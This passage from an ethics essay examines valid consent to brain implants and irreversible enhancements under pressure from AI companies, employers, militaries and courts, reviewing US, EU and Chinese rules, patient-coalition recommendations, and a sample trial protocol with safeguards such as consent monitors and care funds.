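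Companies cause people to lose work to AI, whereas ALS is a natural misfortune. But a company that makes a better or cheaper product doesn't usually violate the rights of the people it puts out of work, so on Wertheimer's test they could validly consent to its implant. On Feinberg's view, it matters whether the company made them vulnerable in order to exploit them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI develops AI so that people will need implants. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, says he became interested because he expected very capable AI soon and wanted it to widen people's experience. Zimmerman would ask whether the company is keeping people from a better position they could feasibly have. A company may answer that its competitors would have built the AI anyway. This defence is reasonable for a small firm but weaker for a leading company that has helped to set the pace of AI development.

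A company that causes a problem may have more reason than anyone else to offer a remedy, and it would be odd to criticise an AI company for offering help it could have kept to itself. The danger is in the terms of the offer. Suppose a company deliberately made its AI slow and awkward to use from a keyboard so that people would buy its implant. It would then be charging them to escape a disadvantage it had created, much like Zimmerman's trader who buys up all the penicillin. Zimmerman and Feinberg would have good grounds for calling that coercive. Wertheimer would ask whether the customers had a right to better access, which they might have if they had already paid for it.

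Even a company that never does this has a conflict of interest. It earns more from implants if people believe that refusing will ruin them, and the public trusts its leaders, among others, to predict what AI will do. Altman wrote his essay years before Merge Labs existed, so he didn't write it to sell the company's products. But a customer should now be wary of relying on him or Musk to estimate how badly people without implants will fare. If she accepts surgery because the seller exaggerated that forecast, the problem with her consent is a lack of understanding.

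Musk also argues for implants as a way to stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence, but someone with an implant needs a company to update its software and repair it. Unless she could switch to another provider, the implant might make her more dependent on one corporation than she was with a phone.

### Employers

Competition can put pressure on all workers without anyone giving an order, and an employer can also tell a particular worker what will happen if she refuses. Professional cycling has had both kinds of pressure. In a sworn statement published by the US Anti-Doping Agency in 2012, Christian Vande Velde said that Lance Armstrong, the leader of the US Postal Service team, told him in 2002 that he would have to follow a doctor's doping programme to stay on the team. Scott Mercier, who rode for the team earlier, has said that a team doctor gave him steroids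 in 1997. He decided not to take them and left the sport, believing he couldn't succeed without drugs.

Vande Velde's case is fairly clearly coercion on Wertheimer's test, provided he had no reasonable alternative, because a team has no right to drop a rider for refusing to cheat. Mercier could have kept riding for a while, but his rivals' drug use had made honest riding much less rewarding. The drugs were banned in both cases, so it was easy to say who was in the wrong. It would be harder to say with a legal implant. The cycling cases also show that a ban does little if employers and competitors expect everyone to break it.

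An employer can offer an implant without putting anyone under much pressure. In 2017 Three Square Market, a technology company in Wisconsin, offered its staff a chip the size of a grain of rice, which went under the skin of the hand and let them open doors and buy snacks. About half accepted, and the others kept their jobs. The chip was easy to remove and didn't affect the brain, so this was a very mild case, but it shows that employees can turn down an implant when there is no penalty for refusing.

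If an employer tells an employee to have the implant or lose their job, the threat makes the employee's consent invalid. Bonuses are harder to judge. An extra $20,000 a year for employees with implants adds an option, and someone on a good salary can decline it. But if the company pays for the bonus by freezing everyone else's wages, the pay of those who refuse will fall in real terms every year, and after ten years the bonus may have much the same effect as a threat.

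Applying the condition only to new staff doesn't help much either. An applicant has no right to any particular job, and if only one company requires implants, she can look elsewhere. But if all the companies in her profession require them, she is as badly placed as an employee who faces dismissal. The requirement seems fair for the few jobs that might be impossible without an implant, such as testing new implants. It is much less fair where an implant would only make someone a little faster at work that people already do without one.

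An implant from an employer also makes it harder to leave the job. If the company owns the device and pays for its upkeep, an employee might put up with worse pay or longer hours to avoid losing that support. Even if her consent to the surgery was valid, she could have much less bargaining power afterward.

### Armed forces

Soldiers can't simply resign, and they have a duty to obey lawful orders. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot dropped a bomb on Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing four. Lawyers for him and the other pilot on the mission said that the Air Force had pressed them to take dextroamphetamine, a stimulant crews called the "go pill". The Air Force denied that the drug was to blame and said that pilots took it voluntarily. It told pilots in the consent form that they would not be punished for refusing, but that a commander could find a pilot who refused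 unfit to fly a particular mission.

That condition is reasonable in one respect, since a commander shouldn't send out an exhausted pilot. But the Air Force also decides how long missions last and how much rest pilots get. If it could have given them more rest, it was partly responsible for the tiredness that made the drug hard to refuse. A pilot who worried about his career would have good reason to take the pill whatever the form said. The same would be true of an officially voluntary implant if commanders favored people who had it for the best assignments.

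Armed forces have also treated troops without their consent. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA allowed the Pentagon to give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a drug meant to protect them from nerve gas, without asking them, although the agency had not approved it for that use. A federal appeals court upheld the decision. In 1998 Congress gave only the president the power to waive consent in such cases. The drug was meant to keep soldiers alive in an attack that commanders thought likely. An implant that made someone a faster drone operator would need a much stronger justification.

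An army can order soldiers to risk their lives, but its right to give orders doesn't extend to putting implants in their brains or altering their neurons. That right ends with a soldier's service, while the implant or altered neurons would remain. She would have to live with any change to her mood or memory for decades afterward, and somebody would have to maintain the device.

The American military seems to have recognised part of the problem. In 2018 its research agency, DARPA, started a programme to develop non-surgical brain interfaces for able-bodied service members. A soldier asked to wear a headset still faces pressure from higher ranks, but she hands it back at the end of a shift. If her agreement turns out not to have been free, that is far easier to put right than it would be with an implant.

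## What developers and regulators should require

American military research rules already deal with some of the pressure from higher ranks. Officers may not influence whether the troops under them join a study, and they may not attend the recruitment session. When researchers recruit a group for a study with more than minimal risk, an independent ombudsman has to make sure the troops know they can refuse.

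These rules address a soldier's fear of displeasing a commander, which a clearer consent form would not reduce. A safeguard is worth requiring only if it addresses whatever is wrong with the consent. An ombudsman, for example, would not help a depressed patient who thinks the first months of a trial are ordinary treatment.

### What the law requires

The strictest American rules on inducements protect prisoners in research that HHS conducts or funds. The ethics board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. It must find that the advantages of joining, such as better food, medical care or pay, are not large enough to impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks, and that volunteers outside prison would accept the same risks. It also needs assurance that parole boards will ignore participation, and researchers must tell prisoners in advance that joining will not affect their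 parole.

The limit on advantages addresses undue inducement, and the parole rule stops the state from using its control over release to recruit. But a company that pays for its own trial doesn't have to follow either rule, because its trial comes under the FDA's regulations, which call for additional safeguards for prisoners without listing them. The HHS rules also cover only research, so a court can offer a man early release for taking an established libido-suppressing drug, while a federally funded researcher testing the same drug cannot. The man may understand the established drug better, but he is under the same pressure. Where the sentence is a fixed punishment, the parole rule should apply to courts as well as researchers.

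The FDA's consent rules are binding for implants. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers must give people enough opportunity to consider a study and must minimise coercion and undue influence. The consent form must describe foreseeable risks and alternative treatments. Where relevant, it must also include extra costs, the consequences of withdrawing and a promise to pass on important new findings. Sponsors may not promote an experimental device as safe or effective.

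No FDA rule requires a sponsor to pay for maintenance after a trial. Foulkes and colleagues report that the appeals court in the Amgen case urged ethics boards to tell participants clearly that treatment may stop. This warning would correct a misunderstanding but leave participants with the same bad terms.

American device law covers enhancement as well as treatment, because it includes products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. European law is less clear. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product normally counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. An annex also covers six groups of products without a medical purpose, including coloured contact lenses and equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or magnetic fields that penetrate the skull. The detailed safety rules for brain stimulation exclude invasive devices. An implant that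 only recorded from a healthy person's brain does not seem to fit any of the six groups.

The European Commission can add a group of products to the annex if they resemble medical devices in their features and risks, and it should do so before anyone sells such an implant. The manufacturer must then show that the device performs as intended and poses either no risk or only the minimum acceptable one. That standard suits enhancement because it treats no illness that could justify the risk. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues call for EU law to distinguish explicitly between therapy and enhancement.

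China's ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, require a second review by outside experts before clinical research that uses invasive interfaces to treat neurological or psychiatric disease. The wording leaves it unclear whether an enhancement trial would need this second review.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) is guidance that sponsors may depart from if they meet the binding rules another way. It recommends following participants for at least a year and avoiding wording that could make them overestimate their chance of benefiting. It also recommends that sponsors consider excluding people who depend on ventilators, an exclusion that would have ruled out both of the first participants in Synchron's American trial.

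UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency at work. Explicit consent would not protect an employee who signs because she expects to lose her job if she refuses.

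Chinese guidelines from 2024 favour research that restores lost abilities. They allow work on non-medical enhancement only if it is strictly regulated and has clear benefits. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, though the guidelines do not have the force of the review rules.

International research ethics goes further than the law on care after trials. Foulkes and colleagues note that under the 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors, researchers and governments were to arrange post-trial access to beneficial treatments before a study started, and to describe the arrangements during consent. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) turns existing guidelines and empirical studies into practical advice for ethics boards and researchers on recruitment, consent, risk and post-trial duties.

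### What the BCI Pioneers ask for

People who have had brain implants published their own recommendations on 10 November 2026. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) came out of a year of online discussions among coalition members. Ian Burkhart, who helped found the coalition in 2022, developed the project with Amanda van Beinum, a sociologist at York University in Canada, and Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Burkhart led the participants' side with Galen Buckwalter, Scott Imbrie and Buz Chmielewski. A Canadian research council paid for the work.

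The recommendations cover 13 areas, roughly in the order they come up in a trial. The first are access to information and eligibility, and later ones include informed consent, compensation, the privacy of brain data and care after the trial. The Pioneers call the recommendations a first step towards a code of practice, which they want to become binding.

Health professionals are reportedly sometimes reluctant to tell potential candidates about trials. The Pioneers say professionals should not withhold this information, because the choice belongs to the candidate. They suggest that doctors might be more willing if everyone understood that mentioning a trial is not recommending it. The reported reluctance is plausible, since mental health clinicians had referred only 8% of the 1,098 adults whom the depression study attracted. A doctor may stay silent to protect a desperate patient, but this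 also denies the patient the chance to refuse. Some patients will still take any mention of a trial as advice to join, so the doctor should say plainly whether it is.

The Pioneers also want candidates to get help judging a trial's credibility, surgical support, financial protection, data practices and plans for afterwards. Researchers should give candidates contact details for peer groups, because former participants can describe things that a surgeon has never experienced. Ideally, candidates should also hear from people who turned an implant down or had theirs removed, since members of a coalition of participants may be more enthusiastic than most.

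The Pioneers ask for reasonable flexibility on eligibility so that more people can take part, which conflicts with the FDA's long list of suggested exclusions. Sponsors should have to say which exclusions protect people from a dangerous operation and which mainly make the study easier to run.

Participants have complained to The Record that consent agreements often give too little detail about what researchers will do with their data and who will receive it. At the time, the Pioneers planned to turn their guidelines into a template for an addendum to the consent form in every brain-implant study. According to draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, neural data often reflects brain activity people are not aware of. A participant therefore cannot list everything she is revealing, but she can agree to particular uses and recipients, and the researchers can ask her again before adding others.

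Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the Pioneers want participants to have access to their brain data at any time. Embargoes and non-disclosure agreements should not stop participants sharing it with their own doctors. This would also protect later candidates, who will have to decide without knowing that a device failed if earlier participants cannot talk about it.

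The Pioneers ask researchers to maintain devices for a "reasonable period" after a trial, give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal, and set aside extra money to support them through it. Burkhart's implant was removed after an infection where a cable entered his scalp, so the money has to be available from the first day. He spent two or three days a week in the laboratory, four hours at a time. He suggests that participants might like credit as co-authors. Paying participants fairly for their work reduces exploitation, but it doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the risks.

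Newsroom America reports that some of the guidelines are vague and that only a small group gave feedback. Chandler calls the document version one. A binding code would need to replace words such as "reasonable" with numbers.

### Which safeguards are worth their cost?

Any safeguard can exclude some patients from a trial. American courts have held that even dying patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs, so excluded patients will probably have no legal remedy. Regulators therefore have to consider those patients when they write the rules.

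| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the alternative first | The offerer is withholding something it owes, or a better option is missing | Patients, if the sponsor cannot afford the improvement |
| Separating the offerer from whoever controls the alternative | Fear of punishment or hope of favour | Detainees whom treatment would make safe to release |
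| Independent consent monitor | Hidden threats and pressure from family or staff | People too ill to wait for an interview |
| Test of understanding | Mistakes about risks, benefits or purpose | People who have trouble with language or communication |
| Waiting period | Haste and manipulative pressure | People whose disease is moving fast |
| Reversible trial first | Not knowing what the change is like | People for whom no reversible version exists |
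| Repeated consent | Changes in wishes, health or evidence | People who find long conversations exhausting |
| Funds for maintenance and removal | Abandonment and unfair terms | Patients of small companies and academic teams |
| Ban on making jobs or release conditional | Threats and improper demands | People who would welcome the bargain |

### Changing the offer

An organisation that owes someone money, treatment or freedom should provide it before offering an implant. American rules on sterilisation apply part of this idea. In the 1970s, officials and doctors pressed poor women into sterilisation, sometimes by threatening their welfare benefits. Under the rules that followed, patients must be told before any federally funded sterilisation that they will not lose any benefits if they refuse.

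Researchers can improve a patient's options at little expense, even if they owe her nothing. Before discussing surgery with a patient who has ALS, the team could lend her an eye tracker and pay someone to set it up properly. If she then prefers the tracker, the team has spared her an operation she did not need. No trial has measured how often this would change patients' minds, but John Doe withdrew his consent once he expected to be released, which suggests that it sometimes would. The duty should be limited, because if sponsors had to provide round-the-clock home care before recruiting anyone, few could run a trial, and patients would get neither the care nor the implant.

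American transplant law provides a precedent for separating whoever offers the change from whoever controls the alternative. It bars the doctor who declares a patient dead from removing or transplanting the organs. The evidence for such rules comes mostly from what has gone wrong without them. They require extra staff and may keep useful information from the people making the other decision. A man detained only because he is dangerous could miss a chance of release if his review board had to ignore an effective treatment. The board should therefore count evidence that he has become less dangerous, however he achieved it, but give him no credit for simply agreeing to the treatment.

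Some American states already ban compulsory use of simpler implants. California prohibits requiring anyone to have an identification device implanted under the skin, including as a condition of a job or promotion. Wisconsin has banned required microchip implants since 2006, and Three Square Market's scheme was lawful there because staff could refuse. Few employers have wanted to require implants, so these laws have rarely been tested. California's wording might cover a brain implant that transmits personal data, but legislators should make that explicit.

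One drawback of a ban is that an employee who would gladly accept an implant for a better salary could not do so. She could still have an implant that her employer offered to everyone with no effect on pay or promotion. The ban has to cover bonuses as well as penalties, because an employer can disguise a penalty for employees who refuse as a bonus for those who accept.

### Checking the decision

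An ethics board reviews the protocol and the consent form but does not usually meet the participants. Wilkins and colleagues add that American boards see few brain-implant studies and have trouble finding neurologists and neurosurgeons with the right experience. A consent monitor who talks to the participant could notice things that the documents don't show.

In England, living kidney donors must first see an independent assessor, who interviews them alone and looks for pressure or payment. The Human Tissue Authority approves nearly all these donations. Donors under pressure may drop out earlier, or assessors may miss them, so the approval rate is weak evidence of whether the interviews work. But a private interview at least gives a threatened person a safe chance to report the threat. Privacy matters especially when a caregiver interprets for someone who cannot speak, so the monitor should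 bring a way to communicate without the caregiver. One or two interviews cost very little compared with brain surgery, and a national pool of monitors working partly by video could reach people who live far from a hospital.

Tests of understanding have better evidence behind them. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve consent to research. Better-written forms significantly improved understanding in six of 15 trials, multimedia presentations in three of 12, and longer discussions in three of five. Testing people and correcting their mistakes helped in all five trials of that method, but Flory and Emanuel warned that participants may only have memorised the answers.

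Researchers can reduce that problem by asking about a situation the form does not describe, such as what would happen to the implant if the company closed in the third year. Wilkins and colleagues also mention asking the same question several times with slight variations. A strict test could exclude people who read poorly or communicate slowly, so candidates should be able to try again, with help, because the aim is to correct misunderstandings.

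### Time and second thoughts

The sterilisation rules also normally require a patient to wait 30 days after signing, although doctors can shorten this to 72 hours in some emergencies. The wait gives her time away from anyone pressuring her, but it also prevents some women who have made up their minds from being sterilised. Andrea Thurman and Tiffany Janecek followed women in Texas who had asked for sterilisation after giving birth but had not received it, in some cases because consent forms were missing. Nearly half were pregnant again within a year. The federal wait does not apply to women with private insurance, so it mainly affects the poor.

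The length of a required waiting period should depend on how much the person would lose by waiting. For someone with ALS who may have a year to live, 30 days is about 8% of the time left, and a week with an independent adviser would be more reasonable. A healthy person considering an enhancement loses almost nothing by waiting three months.

A reversible trial does not always predict the result of a permanent change. Surgeons commonly try temporary electrodes before implanting a permanent spinal cord stimulator for pain. In 2020, Sam Eldabe and colleagues reported a randomised trial in about 100 patients. Those who had the temporary electrodes first had no more pain relief after six months than those who went straight to the implant. The study did not test consent, and a patient may still learn from the temporary electrodes that she dislikes the sensation, but the extra procedure carries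 its own risks. Regulators should require a reversible trial only when the temporary version has much the same effect as the permanent one.

Researchers should ask for consent again when circumstances change. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describes a safety record kept from before the operation until the end of use, with a set procedure for responding to new information. Researchers could ask for consent at the same points. These conversations should be short because some participants communicate slowly. Casey Harrell managed 6.8 words a minute before his implant, or about 400 words an hour. Repeated consent can authorise only what happens next, so it protects a participant who wants to stop using an implant much better than one who regrets a lesion.

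### Paying for what comes afterwards

Participants may depend on an implant long after a trial, so sponsors should have to set money aside for their care before the first operation. The NIH BRAIN Initiative describes a proposal to plan for participants' needs from the start of a project and explain likely future costs and care during consent. That explanation helps candidates decide, but participants will still need money for care such as battery replacements.

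The device's design affects how much money is needed. *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sirbu, Morley and colleagues, 2025) recommends that implants remain adaptable for at least 12 to 15 years, accept wireless updates and work with common devices. It cites NeuroVista's custom handheld unit as an example to avoid. But more flexible hardware tends to use more power and so produce more heat, and brain tissue can tolerate only about one degree Celsius of warming.

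Coal mining shows how such a fund can fail. Since 1977, American law has required mining companies to guarantee, before they dig, that they can pay to restore the land. Some states let large companies back this guarantee with their own finances instead of cash or outside insurance, and the guarantees were worth little when several of those companies went bankrupt. An independent trustee should therefore hold an implant fund and check every year whether it is still large enough. Small companies and university teams may not be able to afford this alone. A shared fund, with contributions based on the number of implants and public money for academic trials, would keep them from abandoning useful studies.

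### A protocol for an irreversible enhancement

Suppose a company has developed a gene therapy that lets a headset read a healthy person's brain activity in detail, so that she can direct AI faster. Nobody can remove the altered genes. The company wants to test the therapy on 40 healthy adults. A defensible protocol would look like this:

1. A regulator compares the therapy with an ordinary headset. If the headset gives most of the benefit, the trial does not go ahead, however many people volunteer.
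2. The company first tests the therapy in people who cannot speak or move, who have more to gain, and follows them for at least five years.
3. An independent body recruits the volunteers. It excludes prisoners, serving soldiers, and employees of the company and its investors. No employer may ask whether someone has joined.
4. Volunteers receive an hourly rate for their time, with no bonus for going through with the injection.
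5. Each volunteer uses the ordinary headset for six months, to find out how much she wants a faster one.
6. She explains in her own words that the genetic change is permanent, that its effects over decades are unknown, and that better AI may soon make the advantage worthless.
7. A consent monitor interviews her alone, and again after three months. The monitor can stop the process.
8. The doctors treat one volunteer at a time, with a long enough gap to notice early harm. They ask for consent again just before each injection, which is the last point at which refusing can protect her brain.
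9. A trustee holds the money for 15 years of care. If this costs $20,000 per person per year, the company has to deposit 40 × 15 × $20,000 = $12 million, before interest and inflation.
10. The company publishes every serious harm and lets volunteers speak freely about what happened to them.

The headset in step 5 is only a partial substitute for a reversible trial. A volunteer can use it to learn what directing AI with her thoughts is like, but not what the altered genes will do. Excluding employees and soldiers in step 3 shuts out some people who sincerely want to take part, but this is acceptable here because they are healthy and lose no treatment. The same exclusion would be wrong in a trial for paralysis, where a company's employee might badly need the implant and could join through an independent hospital.

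A volunteer who completes these steps would very probably give valid consent, because she understands what is known, nobody is threatening her, and she can go on living well without the therapy.

### Where consent is not enough

Her consent does not settle whether the company should be allowed to ask. If none of the 40 volunteers came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 7%, by the same calculation as for the small implant trials. A dying patient might reasonably accept that risk. If the volunteers are healthy people who want to work faster, a regulator should refuse to allow the trial until results from patients show that a risk that high is very unlikely. This is paternalistic, since some volunteers would accept the gamble, but the company creates the danger and knows far more about it than they do. It is also easier to defend than many paternalistic rules, because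 healthy people lose little by waiting and the harm could be permanent.

Regulators should also prohibit parents from authorising an irreversible enhancement for a child, because the child has no illness that makes the decision urgent and can decide as an adult. They should prohibit employers, courts and commanders from demanding one, because a ban removes the threat behind the demand, which better information or a longer wait would leave in place.

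Whether to allow general sale should be a collective decision, even if the therapy proves safe. The FDA is set up to assess whether a product is safe and effective for its users, not whether it would draw a whole profession into a race that leaves everyone worse off, as implants did in the earlier example. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) includes inequality and wider social effects among the issues that invasive enhancement raises. A legislature could start with a small number of licences and require a public review of their effects on wages, hiring and people without the therapy before issuing more.

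A national ban or licensing requirement would not stop people from going abroad. Phil Kennedy went to Belize to have electrodes implanted in his brain, and other healthy people could travel for a gene therapy. But a few travellers would put much less pressure on their colleagues than a legal mass market would. Governments could reduce this travel by agreeing on common rules, using the UNESCO Recommendation as a starting point.

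The restrictions should apply to particular uses of a technology. A licence could allow the therapy for people who have lost their speech and forbid selling it to healthy office workers. A company that later wanted to give patients functions that healthy people lack would need separate approval.
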